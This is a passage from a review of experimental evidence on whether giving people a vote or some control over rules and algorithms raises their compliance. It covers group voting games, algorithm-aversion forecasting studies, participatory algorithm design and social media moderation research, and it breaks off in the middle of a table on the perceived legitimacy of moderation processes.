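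The two sets of results may still be compatible. Tyran and Feld's players made a separate decision for each possible number of votes, which drew their attention to the count. At Brown, players all knew that their group had chosen the rule, which may have led them to expect cooperation whatever the exact count. Dal Bó and colleagues similarly suggest that a vote may strengthen a norm of cooperation or help people coordinate.

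In *Choosing the Carrot or the Stick?*, Sutter, Haigner and Kocher (2010) let groups decide whether members could reward or punish each other. Groups that chose an arrangement cooperated more than groups that had the same one imposed by the experimenters. They usually voted for rewards, although punishment sustained cooperation even better, so people may comply more with a rule they chose even when it isn't the most effective one. In a 2008 draft of *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman objected that selection could explain the extra cooperation in this experiment, because groups that vote for rewards may contain more people who respond well to them.

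### Experiments that found no effect

Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei also tried their method on a new experiment, in which 216 students at the University of York had 20 minutes to add up two-digit numbers but could browse the internet instead. Students were paid either a flat £8 or 25 pence per correct answer. Some groups of three voted on which it would be. The computer chose for the other groups without a vote, so nobody in them could resent being overruled.

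Students working under piece rates averaged 47.8 correct answers when their group had voted for that pay scheme and 41.0 when the computer had chosen it, a statistically significant difference. But students who wanted piece rates did better under them than other students did, and they were over-represented in the groups that voted for them. After reweighting to correct for this, the gap shrank from 6.8 answers to 3.5 and was no longer statistically significant. The margin of error runs from roughly two fewer correct answers to nine more, so a worthwhile effect is still possible.

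*Majority rule or dictatorship?* (Liu and van der Heijden, 2019) reports a different kind of null result. In the experiment, 114 people at Tilburg University played 18 rounds of a common-pot game in groups of three. Every three rounds, each group could pay to add communication, punishment or a record of members' past behaviour. In some groups the majority decided, in some one randomly chosen member decided throughout, and in others members took turns deciding.

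Liu and van der Heijden expected people to contribute more under arrangements they had chosen democratically. Groups contributed an average of 42.0 out of a possible 60 points per round under majority rule, 49.7 under a permanent dictator and 41.3 under rotating dictators. The difference between majority rule and a permanent dictator was not statistically significant overall. Among groups that had chosen only communication, those with a permanent dictator contributed more in the first round than those with majority rule, but that comparison covers just ten groups.

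This doesn't contradict the Brown result, because the Brown experiment compared voting with a decision by a computer that had no stake in the game, while the Tilburg experiment compared it with a decision by a fellow player who would have to live with the choice. People may care less about having a vote than about whether the decision comes from within their group. If so, a company might get much of the benefit by letting a trusted courier set a rule, though the Tilburg dictators were chosen by lot, not for being trustworthy.

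Other null results are closer to the original experiments. Kingsley and Brown (2016) found no increase in contributions when groups chose their own institutions. Contributions also did not rise when groups could choose how productive those contributions would be. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann (2003) had players vote on minimum contributions that were higher for some members than for others. Voting did not reliably raise cooperation, and players with higher minimums were especially likely to reduce their contributions.

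### Why the results differ

Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei suggest that voting may help only when people's earnings depend on what others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating pays only if the other player cooperates too, so anything that makes players more confident that others will cooperate can change their behaviour. The York students were paid only for their own sums, so they earned the same whether their colleagues worked or read the news.

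Other experiments with real work partly fit this idea. In *Workplace Democracy in the Lab* (Mellizo, Carpenter and Matthews, 2011), performance depended on how groups had chosen their pay scheme, which was either a share of the group's revenue or a tournament. Under both schemes, each person's pay depended on the others' work. In *Disincentives from Redistribution*, Sausgruber, Sonntag and Tyran taxed people's work and redistributed the money. The tax discouraged work much less when people had voted for it. One person's effort again affected what others received, but the researchers attribute the result to legitimacy, as people may find redistribution less demoralising when they have accepted it in a vote. In *Free riding, democracy, and sacrifice in the workplace*, Kamei and Tabero (2023) note that voting had surprisingly weak effects in earlier experiments with real tasks.

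Interdependence can't be the whole explanation, since players in the common-pot games with null results also depended on each other. What people vote on may also matter. Voting to fine free riders suggests good intentions, because a free rider would have to pay the fine, but players can infer little from a vote for a more productive pot, because free riders would gain from that too. This would explain why voting for higher productivity did not help, but nobody has tested the explanation directly across these studies.

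If the explanation is right, a vote should raise compliance more when the benefit of following an AI system's rule depends on whether others follow it. A courier who stops at red lights while rivals ride through them may lose time and orders, so a vote could help by giving couriers some reassurance that the others will stop too. A chatbot user deciding whether to rephrase a refused request gains or loses almost nothing from what other users do, much like a York student adding up numbers. Social networks fall in between, because a user's restraint is worth more in a discussion where others are civil. A vote might still make a difference for chatbot users, because they usually face mild penalties or none, and in St. Gallen a vote made the most difference when penalties were mild.

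### From small groups to AI systems

None of these experiments involved an AI system, and the players understood their rules far better than most people understand an algorithm. A student at Brown could see what a 12-point fine would do, while a courier voting on the weights in a dispatch algorithm would have to guess how those weights would affect next week's orders. The laboratory computer also applied the fine exactly as the group had voted, whereas a chatbot trained on a written rule may not follow it.

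The players were students risking a few dollars, and those who voted usually had between a quarter and half of the votes in their group. They also voted on the rule directly, unlike people who inherit one from earlier members or have representatives choose it. A courier on a large platform would have one vote among millions and could hardly feel responsible for the result, although a large majority might still be a convincing sign of what other couriers intend to do. Dal Bó and colleagues think their findings may apply to villages, firms and academic departments, but say it is unclear how far they extend to a state or nation. In their 2008 draft, they trace the idea to Alexis de Tocqueville, who wrote in the 1830s, with the United States in mind, that consulting the whole people adds greatly to a law's authority.

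## Do people rely on an algorithm more when they can shape it?

Players in the voting games could not opt out of the fine. People who use an algorithm to make forecasts or plan their work can often ignore it, so researchers can measure how many rely on it when money depends on the result. Many people don't use it even when it is more accurate than they are. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, a term that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced in 2015 after finding that people tended to abandon an algorithm once they had seen it make mistakes. The three then tested whether letting people change the algorithm's answers a little would reduce this aversion.

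### Adjusting a forecast

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to forecast real high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and earned a bigger bonus for better forecasts. They could also use a statistical model that analysts had built from thousands of students' records, and they knew that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

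In the first study, people in a university laboratory each made 20 forecasts. Most had to choose beforehand between using the model's forecasts and using their own. Some of these people had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged if they chose it, while others could make limited changes. Another group saw the model's forecasts and could use them as they liked. The second study gave people online the same choice, with tighter limits on changes.

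| Study | What people could change if they chose the model | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 288 people | Nothing | 32% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| | Any 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% |
| Online, 816 people | Nothing | 47% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

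Self-interest can hardly explain the last row. The online bonus was 50 cents for an average error of up to 5 percentiles, and it fell by 10 cents for every further 5. If the model was off by its usual 17.5 percentiles, changing forecasts by 2 would leave the average error between 15.5 and 19.5, and the bonus would be 20 cents anywhere in that range. Participants may have overestimated the effect of such small changes, but those with a limit of 2 changed forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average. They seem to have wanted some control but not to have cared much about the amount.

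Allowing changes also brought people's forecasts closer to the model's, because fewer people rejected it. In the laboratory, the forecasts of people working without sight of the model were 18.66 percentiles away from it on average. People who chose the model and could adjust it by up to 10 moved it by 4.71. Suppose that those who rejected the model were about as far from it as anyone else working alone. Then:

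average distance = share rejecting × their distance + share accepting × their distance

no changes allowed: 0.68 × 18.66 + 0.32 × 0 ≈ 12.7 percentiles

changes of up to 10 allowed: 0.24 × 18.66 + 0.76 × 4.71 ≈ 8.1 percentiles

This advantage disappears if nobody can reject the model. In the first round of a third study, the researchers assigned each of 818 online participants a forecasting method. Those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged were less satisfied than those who could adjust them, but more accurate than those who could adjust them without limit. A company that can impose an algorithm may therefore gain goodwill by letting people alter its output, but lose some accuracy.

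The participants then learned how well they had done and chose a method for a second round. Among those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had never had any control. Having had control seems to have made people more willing to give it up. However, people in the no-control group had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had not found out how inaccurate their judgment was, which may explain part of the difference.

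People also rely more on another person's forecasts when they can adjust them. In a follow-up with about 2,000 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants a model's forecasts and others another person's. The option to adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who relied on the person from 21% to 41%, and the share who relied on the model from 46% to 69%. The increase was about the same in both cases, although more participants relied on the model to begin with.

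### Changing how the algorithm works

Adjusting a forecast is outcome control, whereas helping to write an AI system's rules is process control. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also titled *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, compared the two directly. They recruited people from Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two websites for paid online tasks, and repeated the earlier test of outcome control. They also added conditions in which people helped set up the model before it made any forecasts. Some could change which input factors the model used, and some could choose the type of algorithm that learned from the data.

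Letting people choose the algorithm reduced their aversion to it, but letting them change its inputs did not. Giving people both process and outcome control worked no better than giving them one of the two, which fits the earlier sign that people want some control rather than as much as possible. The results on outcome control only partly matched those of Dietvorst and colleagues. Cheng and Chouldechova note problems in reproducing those earlier results, so the size of the original effect may depend on the participants or the task.

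The result for inputs fits poorly with the courtroom theory, because selecting a model's inputs is the nearest equivalent to deciding what evidence a judge hears, which Thibaut and Walker thought mattered most. One possible reason for the mismatch is that defendants present evidence about their own case, while participants who add humidity or family income to a model aren't telling it about themselves. Choosing an algorithm may also feel like choosing who decides, and defendants similarly liked to choose their own lawyer. Neither explanation has direct support.

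The review *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports that letting business forecasters choose and set up the model can make them more satisfied and less likely to alter the results afterwards. They don't always pick the best model, but they are good at avoiding the worst ones. If choosing the model has similar effects outside forecasting, letting people shape the method could partly replace letting them change each result. This would suit systems that make too many decisions for anyone to adjust one by one.

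Process control is closer to rule-making when people can set how an AI system generally behaves. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) describes an experiment in which 116 people played a cooperative game with an AI partner. They judged the partner more predictable and more effective when they could control its behaviour settings. But each player was setting up their own partner and could choose the behaviour they liked. A team of couriers or the members of an online forum would have to agree on the settings first.

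### Control or understanding?

People might rely more on an algorithm they helped set up because they understand it better, not because they had control. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) varied the two separately in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. Their 280 participants forecast hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time, and could earn a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. They could use a model whose forecasts were off by 80 bikes on average.

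Some participants could not alter the model's forecasts, some could shift them by up to 50 bikes, and some could use them freely. Within each of these groups, about half saw charts of how temperature, wind, time of day and the other factors each affected the forecast. The model made such charts possible because it simply added up a separate contribution from each factor:

forecast = starting value + effect of temperature + effect of wind + …

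Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to 50 bikes raised the share who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9%. This gain was smaller than in the original laboratory study but close to the one found online. The charts made little difference, with 63.9% choosing the model after seeing them, compared with 60.2% of those who did not see them. They also did not noticeably change the effect of being able to adjust the forecasts.

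This is good evidence that control can work without any gain in understanding, but weaker evidence that transparency does nothing. With samples of this size, the margin of error around the 3.7-point difference is about 14 points either way. People who saw the charts also made slightly smaller errors, and Bohlen and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting an effect that small would have required about 1,300 participants. Participants saw the charts once, before they knew they would have to choose, and may not have studied them. Explaining a particular decision to someone when they are upset about it might do more.

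Unlimited control did not harm accuracy in this experiment. The average error was 100 bikes for people who could use the forecasts freely, 109.5 for those with the 50-bike limit and 128.3 for those who could change nothing. Most people still did worse than the model alone, but 68 participants beat it, and all but one of them had access to its forecasts. Some of the changes people make therefore improve the forecasts, and a system that forbids changes loses the knowledge users could add.

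### Dividing goods as a group

Lee and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment on transparency and outcome control with 71 people in 23 groups of two to seven. Each group divided up snacks and drinks that its members could then keep. Unlike a forecaster's adjustment to a number, which affects nobody else, every change that gave one person more left somebody else with less.

The groups used Spliddit, a free website that applies mathematical definitions of fairness to everyday disputes. Each person spread points over the items to show how much they wanted each one. The algorithm then multiplied the points each person's share was worth to them and looked for the division with the highest product, which protects people from getting very little. For two people, a division worth 600 points to one and 500 to the other has a product of 300,000. It beats a division worth 900 and 300, which has a higher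 total but a product of only 270,000.

Participants rated the fairness of the result three times on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the first rating as soon as they saw who got what. Next, an interface explained the algorithm and showed everyone's points in a table, and they gave a second rating. Finally, they could try out other divisions on the screen, discuss them and change the result if the group agreed, after which they gave a third rating. The published figures separate people who were satisfied at first from those who were not. Combining them gives these averages for all 71:

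| | At first | After the explanation | After the chance to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of own share | 5.4 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Fairness of the whole division | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.9 |

After the explanation, the average rating fell from 6.5 to 5.9 among people who had thought their own share fair, and rose from 3.6 to 4.0 among the rest. Some of this change is a statistical artefact, since people who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one when asked again. But the interviews suggest that the explanation also changed some people's minds. Some participants had felt sorry for a person who got an item they themselves disliked, until they saw how many points that person had put on it. Others had assumed that everybody got their first choice, and thought less of the result when they learned that nobody else had.

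The chance to change the result had a clearer effect. It raised people's average fairness rating of their own share by about 0.8 points, or nearly half a standard deviation. Only five of the 23 groups (22%) changed anything. Most participants received exactly what the algorithm had given them and still thought it fairer than before, so a better outcome cannot be the main reason for the increase.

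In interviews, 17 people said that trying out alternatives had shown them there was no better division. This benefit came partly from transparency, but people could get it only by using the controls. More people, 45, said the discussion had helped them understand what others wanted, and 26 valued the human acknowledgement. One participant said that once people were talking, "that's when things started to feel more fair". Discussion and control came together in the experiment, so their effects cannot be separated. Every group also went through the same three stages in the same order, and no comparison group rated the result three times without any control, so some of the rise may come from getting used to the result or wanting to please the researchers.

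Participation also changed whom people blamed. Once they could see how their own points had led to the result, 12 participants blamed any unfairness on how people had allocated their points. "If you feel it's unfair, that's your fault," one said. A company could exploit this by giving users a token role in a poor system and letting them blame themselves for its decisions.

The algorithm's scores sometimes discouraged people from using the control they had. In one group, a participant wanted to give an item to someone who valued it more, and both were happy with the swap. A third member pointed out that the giver's score would fall sharply, and the group left the division unchanged. The power to overrule an algorithm may make little difference if people treat its scores as decisive.

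### Building an algorithm from people's judgments

Spliddit's users could change a result but not the definition of fairness behind it. In a separate project, Min Kyung Lee and another team let people design the rule. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers deliver surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that serve people in need. *WeBuildAI* (2019) describes how donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff built an algorithm to recommend where each donation should go.

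The central problem was how to weigh fairness against efficiency. Sending food to the poorest district may mean a long drive for a volunteer, and people accept different trade-offs. Most can say which of two organisations should get a particular donation, though few could write down a formula, so the researchers asked each participant to compare many pairs of organisations. The pairs differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and how recently each organisation had received food. A computer fitted a model to match each person's choices as closely as possible. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and chose whichever version represented them better.

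A simplified example with two factors shows how this works. Suppose that a donation could go to one of three places:

| | Need (0 to 10) | Drive (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 9 | 30 |
| Pantry | 6 | 15 |
| Church | 3 | 5 |

Let each person score a place as

score = v × need − minutes of driving

where v is the number of extra minutes they think one more point of need is worth. A staff member who prefers the pantry to the shelter must think that 6v − 15 is more than 9v − 30, so v is below 5. If the same person prefers the pantry to the church, then 6v − 15 is more than 3v − 5, so v is above 3.3. Two answers have already narrowed v to between 3.3 and 5. The real models had more factors, and people's answers are not perfectly consistent, so the computer needs many comparisons and looks for the best fit.

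Suppose v is 10 for someone from a recipient organisation, 4 for the staff member and 2 for a volunteer driver. Each person's model scores the three places, and the software turns each model's scores into a ranking. It combines the rankings with a Borda count, a voting method that gives points by position. With three options, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0.

| | Recipient organisation (v = 10) | Staff member (v = 4) | Volunteer (v = 2) | Borda points |
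|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 60, first | 6, last | −12, last | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 |
| Pantry | 45, second | 9, first | −3, second | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Church | 25, last | 7, second | 1, first | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 |

The pantry wins because the Borda count favours an option that nobody ranks last. Counting only first choices would have produced a three-way tie. The software can repeat the calculation for every new donation without another vote. It recommends the highest-ranked places to a member of staff, who makes the final decision.

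The designers also have to decide how much each group's ranking should count. If the recipient organisation's ranking counted four times in this example, the shelter would beat the pantry by 8 points to 7. The researchers asked the participants to decide this too, and they gave the charity's own staff the most weight because the staff knew the whole operation. So participants in a collective process may prefer to leave much of the power with the people who already run the system.

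The evidence on trust and fairness comes mainly from interviews with participants, who were confident that the models represented their beliefs and saw the process as fair. When the researchers applied the algorithm to past donations, it also spread the food more equitably than staff had. But no comparison group received the same algorithm without helping to build it, so participants may have approved because the algorithm was better or because they now understood it. The study also did not measure whether staff later followed the recommendations, or whether organisations that took no part accepted them.

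### Negotiating an algorithm at work

Employees seldom get to train a model of their own judgment, but in Germany they can elect a works council, which represents them in dealings with management. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) describes an OECD experiment that tested whether consulting workers and their representatives could improve an algorithmic management system, meaning software that assigns, directs or monitors work. Workers at three German manufacturing firms tried a simulated system whose design the researchers could alter in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed which design they wanted.

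The negotiators agreed on a design that they judged would keep the firm's productivity gains while making the jobs better. This matters because managers often fear that workers will use any influence to slow the work down. However, the benefits are the negotiators' own assessment of a simulation, and Milanez calls for research with more participants, industries and countries to confirm them. The agreement shows a form of acceptance by the negotiators, but it is little evidence of how closely the rest of the workforce would follow the system on an ordinary shift.

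Formal negotiation does not guarantee that workers gain influence. *Between control and participation*, a case study, follows a logistics company's algorithmic management system through three phases: setting its goals, producing its data and analysing that data. Managers, engineers, data scientists and workers all had some part in the negotiations, and the managers weren't trying to build a surveillance system. But knowledge about the work became more centralised, and the workers lost power. People who contribute their knowledge to an algorithm can become easier to manage as a result, and might then regret taking part.

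Other recent work focuses on how to give workers a say. *The Algorithm and the Crowd* presents a prototype for scheduling shifts that collects workers' preferences, asks for their feedback and shows them how it works. Workers who evaluated it were highly satisfied. *Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026) compares how works councils at three German technology companies tried to influence the adoption of AI tools. Neither study measures whether workers override a system less often when they helped to design it.

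### What workers do with an algorithm's advice

Most field studies that track behaviour vary something other than participation. One took place at Tapestry, a New York fashion company where employees called allocators decide how many of each product to send to each shop. In the study, described in MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?*, some allocators received recommendations from a model whose reasoning they could follow, and others from a machine-learning model whose reasoning they could not. Allocators resisted the machine-learning model less, contrary to the assumption in earlier research.

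Kate Kellogg and her fellow researchers interviewed employees to find out why. Allocators who could follow the model's reasoning often overruled it because they were overconfident that they had spotted a mistake. Allocators were more willing to follow the opaque model partly because respected colleagues had helped develop and test it. This suggests that participation by a few people can make others more willing to follow an algorithm. But the evidence for this comes only from the interviews, because the experiment varied the model and did not test the effect of who helped build it.

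*Algorithm Aversion* studied a large ridesharing platform that began recommending where drivers should go next. When drivers ignored the recommendations, it was mainly because they relied on their own experience of particular places or did what other drivers did. Participation might help with both. Drivers who helped design the recommendations could add what they knew about each area, and if they then followed the advice, others might copy them. But distrust could spread the same way if other drivers thought the company had ignored the drivers who took part.

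Another field experiment randomly assigned gig workers to different kinds of algorithmic control. Kyung, in *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?*, reports that a "collaborative" kind raised workers' earnings and made the work more rewarding in itself. This shows that a less domineering algorithm can benefit workers, but higher earnings could make them like the system whether or not they feel they have a say in it.

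### From one output to a shared rule

The best evidence in this field comes from people who adjust the advice they receive. It shows a large effect on behaviour that costs people money, which at least one close replication has also found. But a forecaster who moves a number by 2 percentiles is certain to get that change, while a courier with one vote among millions has only a tiny chance of affecting the result. The forecasters' indifference to the size of their influence therefore doesn't show that people would value such a small chance. The students who felt better treated after speaking, even though it was too late to change the decision, are probably a closer parallel to the courier.

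Adjusting a result also lets people handle problems that a general rule misses. For example, a courier could add a few minutes to a deadline because of a broken lift or a flooded street. If couriers could only help set the standard deadline, they would still be late in these cases, and might feel worse about a rule they had supported. People might like adjustable algorithms mostly because they can correct mistakes. If so, a platform should let couriers change individual deadlines even if it also consults them on the rules.

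In the forecasting studies, people were free to reject the tool, and having some control over it made them more willing to use it. Chatbot users can't simply reject a rule, though they can try to get around it or switch to another company's product. For them, the most relevant finding is that people who had once been able to adjust the model were later more willing to use it unchanged. If the same were true of rules, people who had real influence for a time might accept later decisions they couldn't change. However, the forecasters completed both rounds in a single session, and those with control had influence over their own forecasts rather than a rule for everyone.

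The fair-division groups come closer to rule-making because their members had to agree. They rated the result as fairer even when they did not change it. They could also see everyone affected and hear their reasons. Large online communities are a harder test because their members can help write and enforce rules for thousands of people they will never meet.

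## Do users follow moderation rules more when they help make or apply them?

No published experiment appears to have let randomly chosen users or communities write their own rules and then counted violations. Social media should be a good place to test whether participation raises compliance, because researchers can use platforms' records of removed posts to see how often people break the rules instead of asking them. The existing studies cover related questions, such as whether people reoffend less after fair treatment and whether they respect decisions that other users make.

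### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

On company-run platforms such as Facebook and X (formerly Twitter), the company writes the rules, and its employees, contractors and software enforce them. Users can report posts and appeal against removals, but they seldom have a say in the rules, although Facebook held some user votes between 2009 and 2012. Software does much of the searching for posts that break the rules. Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022), in *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, cite company figures showing that Facebook removed 31.5 million pieces of content as hate speech, 97.6% of which machine learning had identified.

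Volunteer-run forums are not fully democratic. Reddit consists of thousands of forums called subreddits, and whoever starts one governs it with moderators they appoint. Other members can vote posts up or down, but *Examining the Impact of Digital Jury Moderation on the Polarization* (Micek and Solovey, 2024) points out that only the moderators can create and enforce the subreddit's rules. Reddit's site-wide rules override those of the moderators. Wikipedia comes closer to self-government because its editors settle disputes by open discussion, though critics say newcomers find the process bureaucratic and confusing.

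Volunteer moderators use software too. On Reddit, they can set up a bot called AutoModerator to remove posts, for instance when the author's account is too new or has too low a reputation score. Moderators don't always publish these thresholds, so people can break a rule they had no way of knowing about. In one analysis that Micek and Solovey cite, 69% of removals came without feedback from a moderator.

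Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours that claims more than 105 million verified members, sets its own guidelines, but volunteers from the neighbourhood vote on whether to keep or remove many reported posts. Paid staff and automated systems also take part in moderation (Nextdoor, 2026).

Ordinary members can still influence rules informally. Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, interviewed 40 leaders of subreddits, fan-run wikis and independent social media servers about where their rules came from. Leaders often changed rules when a community was growing or shrinking, but this also depended on how much time they had, their relationships with members, and whether members had a way to give feedback. Leaders adopted some rules that had little to do with members' behaviour, either to make the community look legitimate to other communities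 or to show how it differed from them. Most of the people bound by a user-made rule may therefore have had no part in making it, so a "community-made" rule is poor evidence of participation.

### Fair treatment and repeat violations

Tyler, whose Chicago study linked fair treatment to obeying the law, has tested the same idea on social media with Matthew Katsaros, a former researcher at Facebook and Twitter. For their first paper, published in 2021, they and their colleagues surveyed Facebook users whose posts the company had recently removed, then tracked whether these users broke the rules again. Users who thought the removal process was fair were less likely to break them again, after accounting for their earlier violations. This was true of several kinds of violation, including nudity and harassment.

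The second part was a randomised trial in which some users received an extra message in the week after a removal. *The Procedural Justice Framework for Tech Professionals*, a guide that Katsaros co-wrote for Yale's Social Media Governance Initiative (SMGI), reports a "small but significant" rise in rule-following and a fall in appeals. The guide describes the message as education about the rules, while the researchers originally described it as emphasising the fairness of Facebook's procedures. If it did both, the trial can't show which one worked. Either way, the message informed users but gave them no say in the rules or decisions. Compliance rose while users made less use of appeals, one of the few chances they have to be heard on Facebook.

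The Twitter study was a survey, not a randomised trial. Katsaros and colleagues invited people in mainly English-speaking countries to take the survey if they had broken a rule in the previous 30 days by posting hateful or abusive tweets or promoting suicide or self-harm. Twitter had made each of them acknowledge the violation and delete the tweet before they could use the site again. The researchers combined the answers of 10,487 people with Twitter's records of their violations in the six months before the survey and the 90 days after it. Of these people, 22% broke a rule again in those 90 days.

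People who thought the process fair were less likely to reoffend, but the link was weak. The paper gives its strength as −0.05 in the text and −0.07 in a diagram. These figures are in standard deviations, and for something that a share p of people do, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). With p at 22%, the smaller figure means:

change in reoffending = −0.05 × √(0.22 × 0.78) ≈ −0.02

Someone whose fairness rating was one standard deviation above average was therefore about 2 percentage points less likely to reoffend, or 3 points using the larger figure. Past violations predicted reoffending better than fairness ratings did, and the whole model explained only 3% of the variation in who reoffended.

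Surveyed users who felt that Twitter had let them give their point of view on the removal reoffended slightly less, with a correlation of −0.03. The correlation was −0.08 for feeling that Twitter considered their feedback on what the rules should be and how to enforce them. Only feeling treated with respect had a stronger correlation, at −0.09. This is weak evidence that a say in the rules might matter more than a say in one's own case. But the feedback question measured users' impressions of Twitter, and someone could agree with it without ever having sent the company feedback.

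The bigger problem is that nobody assigned users to fair or unfair treatment. Users who mostly agree with Twitter's rules will probably judge the process to be fair and also break fewer rules, however Twitter treats them. Katsaros and colleagues found some sign of such differences between users. Those who cared more about feeling safe on Twitter reoffended less, and this link was at least as strong as the one between perceived fairness and reoffending. Self-selection may also have distorted the results, since only 5.6% of the people who saw the invitation started the survey. Users whose accounts Twitter had already closed for further violations could not take it.

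Katsaros and colleagues conclude that the process mattered more for later behaviour than whether people agreed with the removal, but their model supports this only narrowly. Judgments about the process and agreement with the decision were both linked to reoffending only through overall fairness. The link to fairness was 0.52 for the process and 0.35 for agreement. Multiplying each by −0.05, the link between fairness and reoffending, and converting as before gives a reduction in reoffending of about 1.1 percentage points for the process and 0.7 for agreement. The two measures also overlap, because one of the seven questions about the process asked whether people understood why Twitter wanted the tweet removed, and people who agree with a decision find it easier to say that they understand it.

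In a 2025 study, Katsaros, Caroline Nobo and Tyler looked for a link between fairness and compliance on Nextdoor, where neighbours vote on removals. *Psychology of Content Moderation*, a set of course notes on the study, reports that among 1,004 people whose content had been removed, those who thought the process fair were no less likely to have posts removed in the next three months, though they visited the site more often. If having users apply the rules made moderation more legitimate, the link between fairness and compliance might be strongest on Nextdoor.

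The Nextdoor result is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks. The estimated link was −0.032, and its reported p-value of 0.532 implies a margin of error of about 0.10 either way, so the true figure could easily be zero or the same as Twitter's. About a third of the respondents did not remember having had anything removed, which makes their views on the fairness of the removal weak evidence. The study also had no comparison group whose posts Nextdoor's staff judged, so it can't show whether the volunteers made any difference.

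### Rules that people can see

Many people break rules because they don't know them. In the Twitter survey, 9.9% of respondents said the site had no rules about behaviour and another 15.7% weren't sure, although Twitter had made all the respondents delete a tweet within the past month. About a third said they had posted the tweet because they thought it was appropriate, and only 1.6% said they had wanted to harm someone.

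*Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2019) describes an experiment that J. Nathan Matias ran in 2016 with the moderators of r/science, a subreddit that then had 13.5 million subscribers. The experiment covered 2,190 discussions. Randomly selected discussions carried a message at the top that welcomed readers, listed what moderators would remove, such as jokes, abuse and medical advice, and mentioned that the subreddit had 1,200 moderators.

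Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* reports that, without the message, a first-time commenter had a 52.5% chance of complying, meaning that moderators let the comment stay. The message raised this by 8.4 percentage points, to about 61%. The increase is roughly three times the difference associated with feeling fairly treated on Twitter, although the two outcomes are not directly comparable. It is also much better evidence of cause and effect because it comes from random assignment.

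The newcomers had no part in writing the rules. They complied more because they could see the rules, or because they learned that many moderators were watching. Any test of participation therefore has to show that it raises compliance by more than this. If a subreddit voted on its rules and violations then fell, the publicity around the vote could account for the whole improvement.

The message also changed who took part. It increased newcomers' participation by 70% on average, perhaps because people felt safer joining a discussion with clear limits. Some of the rise in compliance may therefore come from attracting better-behaved people, without anyone changing their behaviour. It may not have saved the moderators any work either. Suppose that newcomers would have posted 100 comments without the message and posted 170 with it:

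removals without the message = 100 × (1 − 0.525) = 47.5

removals with the message = 170 × (1 − 0.609) ≈ 66.5

Moderators would have to remove more comments, even though a larger share would follow the rules. The number of acceptable comments would almost double, from 52.5 to about 103.5.

Explaining the rules after a violation may also help. SMGI summarises a study of 32 million Reddit posts, which found that people who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. The researchers estimated that explaining every removal could reduce the likelihood of further removals by 20%. Explanations from a bot worked as well as those from a person. This is encouraging for automated systems, but it casts some doubt on the idea that people comply because someone has shown them respect. However, moderators chose when to explain, and may have done so mostly for users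 who seemed well-meaning.

Automated enforcement can change behaviour without user participation. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* reports on 412 million Facebook comments. The study used a regression discontinuity design, comparing comments that the software scored just below and just above a cut-off where deletion became much more likely. Deletion reduced the commenter's later rule-breaking. By contrast, *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes two randomised trials with 200,000 Nextdoor users in which filtering changed what people saw but not how they behaved. The results may differ because people learn more from losing a comment than from a filter that mainly affects what others see.

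### Juries of users

Digital juries let users apply the rules, even if a company still writes them. Jenny Fan and Amy Zhang built a trial version in 2020, in which jurors decided what should happen to posts that might have broken a platform's rules. In one design the jurors voted without talking to each other, and in another they discussed the case in an online chat. According to Micek and Solovey, participants saw juries as more transparent and procedurally just than platforms' usual practices, and discussion seemed to reduce disagreement among jurors. Fan and Zhang did not measure how users outside the jury felt, or whether anyone followed the rules more closely afterward.

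Micek and Solovey extended the experiment to people outside the jury. Liberal and conservative jurors discussed real posts from political subreddits and had to reach unanimous verdicts. Other participants then spent two weeks reading a feed moderated by either these juries or Reddit's own moderators. Both liberal and conservative jurors thought the system was fair and were satisfied with the verdicts, though conservatives saw it as a less legitimate use of a platform's power than liberals did. Readers had similar views of the content whether juries or Reddit's moderators had moderated it. The benefits seem to have gone to the jurors, which would be expected if they come from taking part, but the experiment was too small and short to rule out a modest effect on readers.

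Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, studied more directly how outsiders see juries. They showed 93 American Facebook users four decisions each about real posts, and said that one came from a paid contractor, one from an algorithm, one from an expert panel and one from a jury of users. In fact, the researchers had chosen at random which process to name and whether the post stayed up or came down. Participants rated each process on five questions, including how trustworthy and fair it was, for a total legitimacy score from 5 to 25. At the end, they compared the four processes directly.

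| Process | Legitimacy score, compared with the average of the four | Named as most trusted | Named as most impartial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | +1.14 | 41% | 28% |
| Paid contractors | +0.09 | 14% | 9% |
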